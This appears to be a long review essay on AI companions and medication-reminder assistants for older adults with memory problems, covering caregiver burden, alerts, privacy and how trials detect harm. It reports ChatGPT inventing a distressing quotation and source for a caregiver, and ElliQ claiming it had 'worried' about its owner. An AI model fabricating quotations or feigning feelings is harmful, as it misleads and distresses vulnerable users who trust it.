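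Companions raise a worry about deception because they express feelings they don't have. According to ISPR's *To stay in her home at 85, she let in AI robot* (2026), when ElliQ arrived at the home of an 85-year-old woman in Washington State, it told her, "I was worried they'd deliver me to the wrong house!" Claims that a machine worried about someone, or waited all day for her, invite affection that the machine can't return.

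The best reply is that most owners know what they have bought and can enjoy the pretence, much as people enjoy a character in a novel. This is persuasive for someone with a sound memory, but weaker for a person with dementia who may believe the doll really has been waiting and cut short an outing to get back to it. Her false belief then affects what she does, and she can't agree to a pretence she doesn't recognise.

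In *Building a companion*, Berlinger (2026) studied documents by and for ElliQ's design team and found principles that include preventing overdependence and having the robot present itself authentically. These documents are evidence of what the team intended, but a greeting about being worried fits poorly with the principle of authenticity.

A chatbot that seems human may also put people off. Researchers led by Yow Wei Quin at the Singapore University of Technology and Design had 140 people aged 60 to 89 talk to Ami Chat, a chatbot built on a language model, with a cartoon Singaporean woman as its face. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that participants who saw it as more human-like were less inclined to use it. Those who found it authentic, or felt that the conversation was close and went both ways, were more inclined to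 use it.

The headline overstates this evidence, which relates people's impressions of a chatbot to their intention to use it. To show that older adults prefer less human companions, the researchers would have to offer people more and less human versions and see which they chose. "Authentic" here also meant that the replies felt genuine and responsive, and a chatbot could give that impression while claiming to have feelings. The result does suggest, however, that a chatbot can be good company without imitating a person, which weakens the ethical defence that the pretence is necessary.

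### Whether companions replace people

A companion device could reduce human contact if its owner stopped going to a lunch club, relatives rang less often, or a public agency sent a robot instead of a visitor. Zhang and Qin describe interviews in London and Osaka in which older adults who tried a robot with a language model liked the idea of company but worried that the robot would replace human contact.

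Defenders of companion devices reply that some users have very little human contact to lose. *This robot helps rural seniors stay healthier* (2026) describes remote parts of the United States where residents can go for days without seeing anyone. For these residents, an hour with ElliQ replaces an hour alone. Broadbent and colleagues say the robot suits people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active.

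This reply is right about the people it describes, but they may be fewer than it suggests. In Guangzhou, 33% of the people who used AI for company had limited networks, compared with 17% of the others. Chatbots seem to attract isolated people, but two-thirds of the users were not isolated by this measure. The lonely people in the Tokyo trial all lived alone, yet they reported meeting or phoning friends, neighbours and relatives about 37 times a month. Most people in both groups therefore had contact that a device could displace.

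A device can also bring people together. *Finding ikigai* acknowledges the risk of reduced contact but notes that robots can remind their owners of people to call and activities to join. When the New York widow fell, ElliQ heard her and called a neighbour, then her daughter. Of the ElliQ users who answered the survey, 56% agreed that it helped them connect with others. One woman in Tokyo said she enjoyed talking with her daughter and grandchildren through BOCCO emo, and another said the robot gave her something to talk about with friends.

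The Tokyo trial is the only one of these home studies that directly measured whether a robot replaced human contact. Over four weeks, the change in monthly contact differed by only 0.1 contacts between people with and without the robot. But the 95% interval runs from 7.6 fewer to 7.8 more, so the trial can't rule out a loss of about a fifth of people's usual contact. Four weeks is also too short for families to get used to a robot keeping their relative company. Only the older adults filled in the questionnaires, so no one asked their sons and daughters whether they had skipped calls because the robot was there.

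## Effects on family caregivers

A son who rings his mother less often because she has a talking robot may find caring for her easier, but he may also worry more because he hears from her less. Studies often group both effects under "caregiver burden", which *A Longitudinal Observational Study to Monitor the Outpatient–Caregiver Dyad* defines as harm to a caregiver's emotional or physical health, social life or finances that comes from looking after someone.

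"Reducing burden" can mean fewer tasks, different tasks, less worry or a changed relationship. Suppose a wife reminds her husband about his pills three times a day. If a speaker takes over the reminding, she has fewer tasks. If she then has to update the schedule and restart the speaker when it loses its connection, she has different tasks. She may do as much as before but stop lying awake worrying about the evening dose. The couple may stop arguing about pills, or the husband may resent her for checking up on him from her phone.

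A daughter who lives three hours away does no daily reminding that a speaker could take over, so the main benefit to her would be less worry.

### The Google Home deployments

Salai, Kirton and colleagues (2022) report in *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* that industry has largely driven the use of these assistants in dementia care, and that there is little research on how family carers use them. The fullest evidence from homes concerns mild cognitive impairment and comes from Zubatiy and colleagues. In their first study, published in 2021, they gave a Google speaker to ten pairs of older adults and caregivers for ten weeks. By 2023 they had completed three rounds with 26 pairs, including the original ten, logged 9,328 exchanges and held 26 interviews.

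In the main deployments, the researchers set no tasks and added no software to Google's speaker. Both partners used it most for ready-made functions such as entertainment. Caregivers created most of the reminders and calendar entries, which are more relevant to care.

*Designing technology to support greater participation of people living with dementia* describes the work caregivers did in a Google Home study, apparently the first of these rounds. People with mild cognitive impairment had trouble even remembering that the speaker was there. Their caregivers printed laminated instructions and placed them in view beside the device. They also set up reminders and calendar events so that their partners had less to say to it.

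Older adults tended to speak more conversationally than the smart speaker's fixed commands allowed. Caregivers tended to give the commands themselves rather than keep teaching their partners the right wording. Much of the feedback was about the repetitive work of setting up and maintaining these supports.

Caregivers nevertheless described relief that, once they had a function working, they could leave some of the care and supervision to the speaker. In their later account, Zubatiy and colleagues don't say how many felt this way. The interviews are good evidence that a speaker can ease a caregiver's mind, but not that caregivers had less to do overall, because someone who is relieved that the evening reminder is running may still have spent an afternoon setting it up.

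A caregiver might also need to nag less if the speaker does the reminding. This could not be determined from the logs, which recorded what people said to the speaker but not to each other. A wife might still nag, for example, but ask "Did you hear the speaker?" instead of "Have you taken your pills?"

People with mild cognitive impairment could more easily instruct an LLM assistant themselves, because it doesn't need exact wording. They would still have to remember that it was there. Zubatiy and colleagues' current study of Robin can't show whether this would leave caregivers with less to do, because its participants take part without a care partner.

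### What the Zarit Burden Interview measures

Trials usually measure burden with the Zarit Burden Interview. The full version has 22 questions, each scored from 0 ("never") to 4 ("always"), so totals range from 0 to 88. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, the South Korean pilot study of smart speakers and automated calls, sorts the totals into four bands:

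| Total score | Burden |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | Little or none |
| 21–40 | Mild to moderate |
| 41–60 | Moderate to severe |
| 61–88 | Severe |

The total score measures how strained a caregiver feels, not the number of tasks or hours, and opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose a daughter worries less about her father's pills, which lowers two of her answers by a point each. She now spends her evenings fixing his speaker and feels short of time, which raises two other answers by a point each. Her total would stay the same, even though she would notice both changes.

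Researchers usually give the strain questionnaire to one caregiver per household. If a sister takes over handling the alerts from the brother who fills it in, he may report less strain while hers goes unrecorded.

### Relief in interviews, little change in scores

The trials found no clear reduction in caregiver burden. Burden scores were almost the same with and without the SMART4MD reminder app, and the VOICE-COG trial of an Alexa programme found no significant difference either. In the Korean pilot, which had burden as its main outcome but no comparison group, the average score fell from 17.1 to 16.2 over six months, a change that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval for the change −2.17 to 0.24; P=.12).

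One possible reason why caregivers report relief in interviews while their burden scores hardly change is that many had little burden to begin with. The SMART4MD caregivers scored about 7 out of 48 on a short form of the burden interview, and the Korean average was already in the lowest band. Most of the Korean participants lived alone and were mainly cared for by their children, and the study excluded people whose cognitive impairment would stop them using a speaker, so these families were not under the greatest strain.

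This explanation fits both studies well, but some caregivers can be struggling even when the average score is low. The standard deviation in the Korean study was 7.9 points at the start, so perhaps a third of the caregivers scored above 20. If their scores fell and the others stayed the same, the average would barely change. Separate results for those caregivers would show whether the programme helped the people who most needed it.

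The questionnaire may also be too broad to detect a change in one part of care. A pill reminder deals with a few minutes of the day, while the Zarit total measures the overall strain of caregiving. The Korean results give some support to this idea, because more than two-fifths of the fall in the total came from one item, caregivers' sense of being the only source of support, which fell by 0.43 points on a five-point scale (P=.003).

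However, the researchers tested all 22 questions. If nothing had changed and the questions were independent, there would still be about a 6% chance of at least one P value that low. The speaker also may not have caused the decrease. Staff from the public health centre installed the equipment, helped with faults and telephoned when someone had ignored the daily check-ins for three days, and this support may have made caregivers feel less alone.

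Small samples do not fully explain why these studies found little benefit to caregivers. VOICE-COG was small enough to miss a real benefit, but SMART4MD still had more than 600 pairs after 18 months. The Korean study was smaller, but its confidence interval makes an average fall of much more than two points out of 88 unlikely. A larger study of similar families would probably also find a small average change.

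The scores may also have stayed level because caregivers spent the time they saved on reminders managing the device. Suppose a wife spends five minutes a day reminding her husband, and a speaker takes over all of the reminders. She saves 35 minutes a week. If the speaker took two hours to set up and needs 15 minutes of attention a week, she gains 20 minutes a week and recovers the setup time after six weeks. If it needs 40 minutes a week, because his doses keep changing or the speaker keeps mishearing him, she spends more time than she did before.

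The Google Home caregivers took on new work, and so did the wife in one of the Remindful homes. Neither study timed this work, so it is unclear whether caregivers ended up with less to do overall. In SMART4MD, many users hardly opened the app. That is a simpler explanation for why it didn't relieve caregivers than a transfer of work, which doesn't explain the result particularly well.

Families sometimes use these assistants to share caregiving among relatives. *Distributed Caregiving for Cognitively Impaired Individuals* (Alemi, Loughman and Uriyo, 2023) describes a single case in which distant relatives used an Echo Show and Google Home to provide company and entertainment for someone with cognitive impairment, with the aim of reducing the time any one caregiver had to give. This could help even if the total hours stay the same, because a distant relative may enjoy an hour's video call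 while the main caregiver rests. One case can't show how often this happens.

In the Korean programme, some of the care work moved to public employees and a security company's control centre. The study did not include staff time among its outcomes, so it can't show whether the programme reduced the total work of care or only shifted part of it to paid staff.

The low starting scores best explain the results of the two larger studies, and the breadth of the questionnaire probably contributed. The relief caregivers described may therefore be real, though they may also have been polite to the researchers. Plausibly, some caregivers worry less about particular tasks, while the overall strain of caring changes little.

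### Alerts that reassure

Caregivers' worry is hard to relieve without information, so many assistants send alerts to their phones. Alerts from MATCHA, the scripted check-in program, can reassure caregivers without good reason.

At first, MATCHA notified both partners only when nobody answered a check-in. Caregivers wanted to know each time their partner had responded, and one asked for a text "whenever he has taken a medicine". Mathur and colleagues then changed the setting so that a notification went out every time a check-in began. Caregivers got more messages, but these did not confirm that their partner had answered the check-in or taken the medicine.

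One caregiver, aged 76, was usually outside when her husband's evening medicine was due. She liked the alert because "then I can know that he has taken the medications". However, the alert showed only that the speaker had started prompting him, so she would have received the same message whether he took the pill or ignored the speaker.

The original alerts were less welcome but more informative. They came only when the person hadn't answered a check-in, so they gave the caregiver a reason to go in and see if anything was wrong, although many would have been false alarms because people left most of the early check-ins unanswered. A better design would send one message when the person answers and a different one when they don't.

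Caregivers' reassurance can be justified. Caregivers told Mathur and colleagues that they still sometimes checked in person, but felt calmer because MATCHA would ask if they forgot. This is a sensible way to use the speaker, because they treat it as a backup and not as proof that the medication was taken. It also means that their worry fell more than their workload did.

### Alerts that add duties

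One daughter was glad that MATCHA's notifications let her "keep a check on" her mother, but she said she sometimes double-checked with her mother just in case. A daughter at work who might once have asked about the pills only in the evening may now look at her phone when each dose is due and then ask as well. A granddaughter in the Remindful study found such messages comforting at work, but a caregiver who can't leave a meeting may learn of a problem she can do nothing about.

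False alarms also add work. In the Korean programme, smart speakers activated the "Help me" command, which connected people to a control centre, only three times among 100 people in about six months, each time because the speaker had misinterpreted something else. Staff at the centre dealt with these false alarms, but in a family without such a service, a daughter might have to leave work to check on her mother.

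### Privacy and the older adult's say

Privacy from a technology company and privacy from one's family are separate concerns. To address the first, Zubatiy and colleagues told participants not to reveal important personal details to the Google speaker. This protected participants' data but conflicted with their wish for an assistant that remembered earlier conversations. Robin's protected university server is meant to let residents speak more freely.

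A son with access to his mother's reminder system can see that she missed two pills, even if the data is on a secure server. Some people are happy to share that kind of information. A man who used MATCHA said that when the doctor asked about his medicines, "we always feel like we have to say yes", and he thought it would help if Google could give the doctor the record directly. He was choosing what to share and with whom, but a mother has much less choice when her children install the system and keep the password.

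Steinfeld, Forlizzi and Zimmerman (2025) interviewed ten pairs of older adults with cognitive decline and their informal caregivers. The older adults, who were of lower socioeconomic status, exercised control over their care by giving particular tasks to particular caregivers. If a woman lets her niece handle her medicines and her son handle her bills, an assistant that sends them both the same daily summary would undo that arrangement, even if each item seemed harmless.

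Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, showed storyboards of possible AI assistants to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs, each made up of an older adult in early decline and their caregiver. Those in decline wanted an assistant to ease the burden they felt they were becoming, but they and their caregivers worried about its access to personal information. Some older adults thought an assistant that knew them well could speak up for their wishes when they no longer could.

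Nobody in the storyboard study lived with such an assistant, so it is evidence of people's hopes and fears rather than of the assistant's effects. It does suggest a problem with consent. A man who feels guilty about the trouble he causes may agree to alerts he dislikes to make life easier for his wife. His agreement matters, but it would be worth asking him again after a month, without his wife in the room.

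Some researchers are trying to help families discuss these choices before they buy anything. *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use* is the registry entry for a trial with 120 pairs, each a person with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia and a care partner. Half will use a web application that explains the options and helps them discuss what the person wants. The researchers present this as also relieving caregivers, who otherwise have to decide without knowing the person's preferences. The entry gives no results.

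### When family members disagree

Researchers who include both partners don't always question them separately. Zubatiy and colleagues held 26 interviews for 26 pairs, so anyone who disliked the speaker may have had to say so in front of the person who had set it up. MATCHA's researchers collected separate usability ratings from the two partners, which is better, but the ratings covered the device, not being monitored.

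Researchers sometimes interview someone else in place of the older adult. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of how people with cognitive impairment use generative AI, included 45 people, but 14 of them took part only through interviews with seven relatives and seven doctors. This method includes people who couldn't have managed an interview, but it records a caregiver's view of their autonomy rather than their own view.

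Researchers have studied disagreement among caregivers even less. In one of the focus groups that shaped MATCHA, a participant came with three adult children who lived in different cities. However, only one caregiver per household took part in the MATCHA deployment, and Mathur and colleagues left larger care teams for later research. Remindful included a wife and her brother who wanted different things from the system, which is different from disagreeing about whether to use it.

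Chang and colleagues cite earlier research on home monitoring in which older adults and their adult children came into conflict over sharing the data, as well as work on whether an assistant should keep one family member's secrets from another. With a scripted reminder, who can see the data depends mostly on who has the login. Privacy is harder to settle with an LLM assistant, because a daughter could ask it what her father talked about that morning.

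Singh and Martin-Hammond held workshops with nine older adults and family caregivers for *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*. Participants hoped voice assistants would automate daily health tasks and provide companionship. They had concerns about privacy, cost and autonomy, and doubted that a voice assistant alone could meet the complex needs of family care. This doubt fits the home studies, in which someone always had to set up the assistant and decide what to do when it failed.

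### Caregivers' own use of AI

Caregivers have also begun to use chatbots for themselves. Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 are mostly anecdotes, so they show what can happen but not how often.

*AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs* (Hughes Spruill, 2026) describes Heather Ruby, a Michigan woman whose husband had been diagnosed with cancer. She didn't want group sessions or counselling, so she asked ChatGPT how to care for him and whether it was healthy to feel angry. She named the chatbot Lloyd and said it got her through her emotions "in the middle of the night". Three months after the diagnosis, she began building an app to support other caregivers.

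The caregiver's relief seems genuine, and few other sources of support are available at three in the morning. But she now has a product to promote, and her husband was not an older adult with memory problems. A chatbot used this way might ease a caregiver's distress or answer a practical question, but it would not reduce the caregiver's daily work.

Chatbots can also add to caregivers' distress. A writer for the trade publication Mobility Management asked ChatGPT about caregiving, and its answer quoted someone as saying that people who leave their parents behind "can never enter heaven". The writer didn't believe this but couldn't stop thinking about it, and spent hours that night asking for the source. ChatGPT eventually replied that it had made up both the quotation and the person it came from.

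## What a study must do to detect an unintended effect

A trial of chatbots for caregivers could easily miss a bad night like the one that followed ChatGPT's invented quotation. The caregiver might still rate the chatbot as useful, and the final questionnaire probably wouldn't include a question about lost sleep.

An unintended effect is a change that an assistant causes but nobody aimed for. It may be welcome, as when a wife in the Remindful study used her husband's reminders as a cue to check on him. It can also be non-medical. The University of New Hampshire, which is testing a dementia-care robot with five families, reports that a reminder began to affect one man's sense of independence because he already knew he could do the task.

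An adverse event is anything medically bad that happens to someone during a trial, whatever the cause. *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "adverse reaction" for an event the treatment caused. If a man with a talking dispenser trips over his cat and breaks a wrist, that is an adverse event but not an effect of the dispenser. If he falls because the dispenser got him to take all his blood pressure pills, the fall is both an adverse event and an unintended effect.

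Designers foresee and accept some drawbacks. For example, a locked dispenser stops someone taking out tomorrow's pills for a day trip, but its makers accept this because the lock also prevents double doses. A device that fails to help, by contrast, changes nothing, because the person ignores its reminders and takes the same pills as before.

Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, advise researchers not to write "side effect", which patient representatives felt played down harms, or "safe", which can suggest there is no risk. They also object to "unintended events", because all harms are unintended. That objection is fair for drug trials, but "unintended" is still useful for assistants because their unplanned effects include good ones.

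### Why studies of benefit miss harm

Researchers who hope to show a benefit usually choose one main outcome and recruit just enough people to detect a change in it. Junqueira and colleagues point out that such trials are often too short to reveal harms and too small to detect rare ones, and that they tend to exclude people with other illnesses.

When the main outcome of a reminder trial is adherence, a participant who was harmed can be counted as a success. This would have happened with the 96-year-old in the pill organiser trial, whose adherence rose before his hypoglycaemic episode.

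Researchers may also leave out harms they know about. Junqueira and colleagues cite evidence that published reports of psychiatric drug trials omitted more than half of the deaths and suicides.

### Comparison group and length

Falls and hospital stays are common in old age, so researchers need a comparison group to tell whether an assistant caused more of them. They also have to look equally hard for harm in both groups. If a nurse rings the assistant group every week about technical problems but the other group twice a year, she will hear about more falls in the assistant group even if the assistant is harmless.

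The groups have to be large. Suppose 5% of people have a serious fall in a year and an assistant doubles this to 10%. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few teams can afford that many robots. Broadbent, who has studied ElliQ, told The Robot Report that even the relatively cheap robot seal PARO costs around $3,000 to $5,000, so giving robots to 200 people is expensive.

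How long a study should last depends on the effect. A user could take a double dose on the first day, but dependence on prompts takes weeks to develop, and a son may take months to get out of the habit of ringing his mother. Mahmood and Huang cite a review that found only 21 longitudinal studies of voice assistants in older adults' homes.

### No adverse events among 15 people

A small study in which nobody comes to harm is less reassuring than it sounds. If each person has the same chance p of an adverse event during the study, and one person's event doesn't affect another's, the chance of seeing no events among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with zero events at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

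p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 people, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18, so the true rate could be as high as about 18%. Dividing 3 by the number of people gives a quick approximation, which is 20% here and becomes more accurate as studies get larger.

| People in the study, none with an adverse event | Highest rate still compatible with this |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The trial directory Veeva lists a study in which 15 people use the Genius Pillbox for a month, with no comparison group. Suppose people like these each have one serious fall every ten years on average. There would then be an 88% chance that no one in the study had a serious fall during the month. If the pillbox doubled the rate, the chance would still be 78%, so a month without serious falls would provide almost no evidence about whether the pillbox causes them.

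One or two events are also hard to interpret. Basapur and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors*, tested a dispenser made by HiDO Technologies, which recognises its user's face and films each dose. They tested it in a clinic with 35 pairs of patients and caregivers, first in a group of 15 pairs and then in a group of 20. Two patients in the first group had a critical error, which stopped the device from dispensing properly, and none in the second group did. Better instructions may have helped the second group. But if nothing had improved, two errors spread at random among the 35 patients would both fall in the first group about one time in six.

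### Who takes part and who leaves

Researchers often exclude the people most at risk, usually to protect them. The Genius Pillbox study is open only to people who make fewer than two errors on a six-item cognitive test. Basapur and colleagues contacted 316 pairs to enroll 35, and excluded people whose cognitive problems or illnesses might have made taking part unsafe. Mahmood and Huang recruited some participants through earlier ones, and warn that this can produce a group with similar lives. A low rate of harm in such studies may not hold for people with dementia who live alone and get a device from a public agency.

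Harm can also disappear from the results when people leave. In this invented trial, the assistant doubles the number of people who fall, and most of those who fall while using it drop out:

| | Assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 100 | 100 |
| Fell during the trial | 20 | 10 |
| Fell and dropped out | 15 | 2 |
| Dropped out for other reasons | 5 | 18 |
| Completed the trial | 80 | 80 |
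| Completed the trial and reported a fall | 5 (6%) | 8 (10%) |

Researchers who question only the people who complete the trial would conclude that the assistant prevents falls. The equal dropout rates would not reveal the problem, because people left the two groups for different reasons. The similar dropout rates in SMART4MD's two groups therefore do not rule out this kind of distortion.

Researchers can address this by continuing to follow people after they stop using the assistant. At the start, they can ask permission to telephone participants later or check their hospital records. If this fails, they can at least work out the range of possible results. In the invented trial, between 5 and 25 people could have fallen in the assistant group and between 8 and 28 in the other, so researchers couldn't conclude whether the assistant made falls more or less common.

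### Naming harms in advance and asking about them

Junqueira and colleagues distinguish systematic assessment, in which researchers check everyone for a harm in the same way, from non-systematic assessment, which relies on what people happen to mention. Systematic assessment requires researchers to name the harms beforehand. For a reminder assistant, these should include doses taken twice, falls, low blood sugar or blood pressure, and distress when the device stops working.

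Naming a few main harms in advance also makes false alarms less likely, because the more harms researchers compare, the more likely it is that one will differ by chance. The same is true of VOICE-COG's 16 scores.

Studies still need open questions because researchers can't predict every effect. Honeywell's researchers could hardly have known to include on a checklist that people would open their pill containers just to stop the reminder calls.

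No single source covers every harm. Someone with memory problems may forget taking a double dose, and a daughter at work may not know that her father fell. Hospital records include only injuries that brought someone to hospital. Friendly participants may also hold back complaints. When Mahmood and Huang invited people to join later projects, some praised the speaker almost as a way of thanking the team.

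Whoever decides what caused an adverse event should not know which group the participant was in, because that knowledge can bias the decision. This matters more when the manufacturer is involved. HiDO's chief executive and chief technology officer co-wrote the clinic study, and its staff helped demonstrate the dispenser. In a home trial, it would be better for someone independent to collect and classify the adverse events, though the company's involvement in the clinic study doesn't mean anyone hid anything.

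The main reporting standard for randomised trials is the 30-item checklist in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Researchers who follow it state their objectives for both benefits and harms, explain how they defined and assessed harms, and report all harms or unintended events in each group, as well as how many people left each group and why.

Two older extensions add points specific to technology. CONSORT-EHEALTH (2011), for web and mobile programmes, lists technical problems and privacy breaches as harms to report. Under CONSORT-AI (2020), researchers should describe any analysis of the system's errors or justify not having done one. Neither has an item on over-reliance or on how people manage once they no longer have the device.

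These checklists cover how researchers report a trial, not how they design it. A team that never asked about double doses can comply by reporting that it didn't ask. Many teams don't do even that. Junqueira and colleagues looked at reviews covering 522 trials and found that reporting of the items on an earlier harms checklist ranged from 9% to 69%.

### A design that would measure reliance

A trial could measure dependence on prompts by turning the reminders on and then off again. Everyone would get a silent device that records the time and amount of each dose, and chance would decide who also got reminders:

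| Weeks | Assistant group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Recorder only | Recorder only |
| 5–16 | Recorder and reminders | Recorder only |
| 17–18 | Recorder only | Recorder only |
| 19 onwards | Reminders return | Reminders on offer |

Suppose both groups take 80% of their doses in the first month. In weeks 17 and 18, the comparison group takes 74% and the assistant group 66%. The assistant group's rate has fallen by 14 points, but it would probably have fallen by 6 anyway, perhaps because people's memories had worsened or they had got used to the recorder. The remaining 8 points are the estimate of dependence. Without the comparison group, researchers would have blamed the reminders for the whole fall. The recorder would also show any second doses taken soon after a reminder.

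Over-reliance is harder to measure because researchers can't give people wrong instructions about real medicines. They can use a harmless substitute, much as Basapur and colleagues had people dispense vitamin C and only pretend to swallow it. For example, an assistant in the home could tell people each day which coloured token to move from one bowl to another, while a printed card showed the correct colour. On some days the assistant would name the wrong colour. Researchers could count how many wrong instructions people followed and how many right ones they ignored.

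The token test would give only a rough estimate. People may check a token less carefully than a heart pill, which would exaggerate over-reliance. They would also have to agree beforehand to receive some wrong instructions, which would make them more alert than usual. Catching the errors might make them distrust real reminders, so researchers should run the test after the dose measurements and explain afterwards which instructions were wrong.

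With an LLM assistant, researchers would also need to save each reply and record which version of the model produced it, since the developer may update the model during the trial.

Researchers should measure outcomes for caregivers too, and question them separately from the older adult. These outcomes could include the minutes caregivers spend on medicines and on the device, how often alerts interrupt them, and how often they visit or call. This matters most during the two weeks without reminders. If a wife steps in when the speaker stops giving reminders, her husband may take as many pills as before. The dose record would then show no dependence on the device, although she is back to reminding him three times a day.

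### Withdrawing reminders when memory is failing

The main objection to a planned withdrawal is that it takes something useful away from people who need it, mostly for the benefit of others. But reminders stop anyway when a device breaks or the researchers collect it at the end of a study, and a planned two-week pause with someone watching the dose record is safer than an unnoticed outage. Honeywell's two-week pause in 2003 suggests that this is feasible.

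This reply is convincing for medicines that people can miss for a day or two with little risk, but not for insulin, blood thinners or epilepsy drugs. A doctor should decide which medicines a pause can include. If the recorder shows no dose by a set hour, someone should phone the person. Because the call is itself a reminder, researchers should count that dose as missed even if the person then takes it. For people who can't safely miss any of their medicines, researchers could pause only the reminders for other tasks, such as watering plants, though this would be weaker evidence about how they take their pills.

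Consent is harder to obtain from people whose memory is failing. Basapur and colleagues used teach-back, in which people explain the study in their own words so that staff can check their understanding. Even then, someone who understands a year-long trial in May may have forgotten by December why a camera is filming them. Researchers therefore need to ask for consent again during the trial, and to treat covering the camera or turning away as a refusal. They should also explain a pause in reminders again before it starts, and restore the reminders if the person becomes distressed.

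A caregiver can help decide whether someone takes part, but may have an interest in keeping a device that makes caring easier. Excluding everyone who can't give full consent would avoid this conflict, but families would still buy the devices for relatives with advanced dementia, with no evidence about the risks. For a low-risk study, it seems better to include such people if a representative consents and they show that they are willing.

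### Trials under way in late 2026

In the trial announced in UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026), people are using the HiDO dispenser at home. UC Davis' *Improve Medication Safety for People Living with Dementia* explains that the cameras record every dose and caregivers can see the videos online. Participants must be able to consent or at least show agreement (assent), and must have a partner who receives alerts about missed medicines.

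According to the registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2026), the trial aims to randomly assign 50 people with dementia to the dispenser or their usual method for 12 months. It should end in December 2027. The researchers expect the dispenser to improve adherence, but the entry's only outcomes are a test of memory and thinking and a questionnaire about everyday mental abilities. The dispenser could greatly improve pill-taking without changing either score.

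The trial is long enough for some unintended effects to appear, but neither listed outcome would detect extra doses, falls or caregiver strain. The researchers will presumably record serious adverse events, but if the groups are equal in size and none of the 25 people with the dispenser has such an event, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. The videos could show what people do with their pills, but only in the dispenser group, so a fair comparison of adherence would need another measure, such as a pill count, in both groups.

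A pharmacist reviews each participant's medicines before the trial begins and works with the prescriber to address any that are unsuitable. This protects participants well, but it means the trial can't show what happens when a family buys a dispenser without such a review. Veeva's *Preventing medication mismanagement in people living with dementia* describes an earlier version of the project, which was to enrol 70 people with both dementia and diabetes whose blood sugar, blood pressure or another health marker had been hard to control. That group would suit a study of whether suddenly taking every pill causes harm.

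UC Davis also lists a larger trial of HiDO's HomeCare system, but the trial was not yet accepting patients. It will follow 120 people with dementia for 12 months, with adherence as the main outcome. Other outcomes include hospital stays, emergency visits, caregiver burden and changes in how people manage their medicines. These outcomes are much better suited to finding harm, but the trial is still small. If 30% of people in the usual-care group went to hospital during the year, the figure in the other group would have to reach about 55% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Neither UC Davis trial lists a period in which people stop using the dispenser, so neither is set up to measure dependence.

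The University of Michigan is preparing a trial for older adults who live alone and have memory concerns. Tundra Space's *Home-based Monitoring & Enabled Medication Independence With New Digital Tools* describes an online tool in which participants record their own problems and symptoms. This could reveal harms that no caregiver is there to see, if participants remember to record them.

The Texas study of ElliQ has a different purpose. UTMB will place the robot in the homes of people aged 65 and over for about eight weeks to learn how they use it, what they find helpful and what doesn't fit into their day. Melissa Morrow, who leads the study, says it will also be a finding if ElliQ doesn't fit into someone's life.

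Open questions like these are a good way to discover annoyances and other effects that nobody predicted. But the announcement mentions no comparison group, so the study is unlikely to show whether ElliQ changes loneliness or pill-taking. Eight weeks is also a short time to see whether relatives visit less. With little extra work, the researchers could learn something about attachment and dependence by phoning participants a month after the robot is removed.
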